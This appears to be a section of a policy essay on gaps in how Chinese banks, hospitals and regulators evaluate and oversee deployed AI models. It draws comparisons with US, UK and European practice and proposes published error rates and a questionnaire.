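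Evaluations often measure different things because testers have different concerns. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT found that Chinese evaluations focus on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign ones focus on advanced risks and malicious intentions. A bank could therefore buy a model with a good Chinese content score and a good Concordia report and still know almost nothing about how well it reads mortgage documents. 杨 and colleagues likewise argue that existing safety benchmarks are too narrow to show how models behave across fields.

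The easiest shortfalls to fix are those where people don't follow the rules. Setting a password on a model server takes minutes, and a hospital can scan its network every night for servers without one. The same scan can find a server that an employee set up without telling anyone. An annual MLPS test could miss that server if it isn't on the hospital's list.

Unpublished evidence makes the other causes harder to identify. If a bank doesn't release its error rates, an outsider can't tell whether it has tested carefully, used the wrong test or not tested at all. Banks have good reasons to keep some details private, since a list of successful attacks would help criminals and test files may contain customers' data. But a bank could publish its error rate, the number of files it checked and the version of the model without revealing either.

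### Whether the gaps are deliberate or specific to China

Chinese officials acknowledge that the rules need work. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be built quickly. Chen wrote in a CAC magazine that more than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June, and that AI was making it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that technological advances are outpacing existing laws and making regulation harder. This is true of agents, but less so of the case in which a stranger downloaded an employee's files, because existing rules already prohibited what the employee did.

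On a more favourable reading, many of the gaps are deliberate and temporary. Regulators often publish a guideline before most organisations can meet it, so that suppliers know what to build. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that TC260's priorities in 2026 included risk grading for applications, agent safety and guardrails. Several of the resulting standards are still drafts, and the NFRA hasn't published its promised technical framework. It would be unfair to count a bank as failing a standard that doesn't exist yet. Keeping models in an assistive role while the standards develop is also a sensible way to introduce them, provided staff have time to check the output.

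This reading explains the missing standards better than the missing measurements. A bank doesn't need a national standard to count how often its tool misreads a figure, and the best time to start counting is during a slow introduction, while people still check most of the output. A bank that expands a tool from 50 users to 5,000 without recording its errors learns little from doing so in stages.

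Practice also improves unevenly. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the advanced models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Regulators may therefore have to wait longer for practice to catch up with their guidelines on agents than they did for better content filters.

Other countries have many of the same problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its index grades developers, not the banks and hospitals that use their models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established channel for reporting vulnerabilities.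 In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% said they had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, often because it came from outside suppliers.

China does better in some respects. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) praised practices that Chinese law requires of developers, including content labels and incident reports. The filing system also lets officials test many public models before launch. The clearest advantage of the US and UK evidence is that researchers asked more than 2,000 hospitals and more than 100 financial firms what they do, and published the answers even though they were unflattering. China's regulators could do the same with a short questionnaire asking each bank which of its high-risk tools it has tested on its own files, how many files it used and how many errors it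 found.
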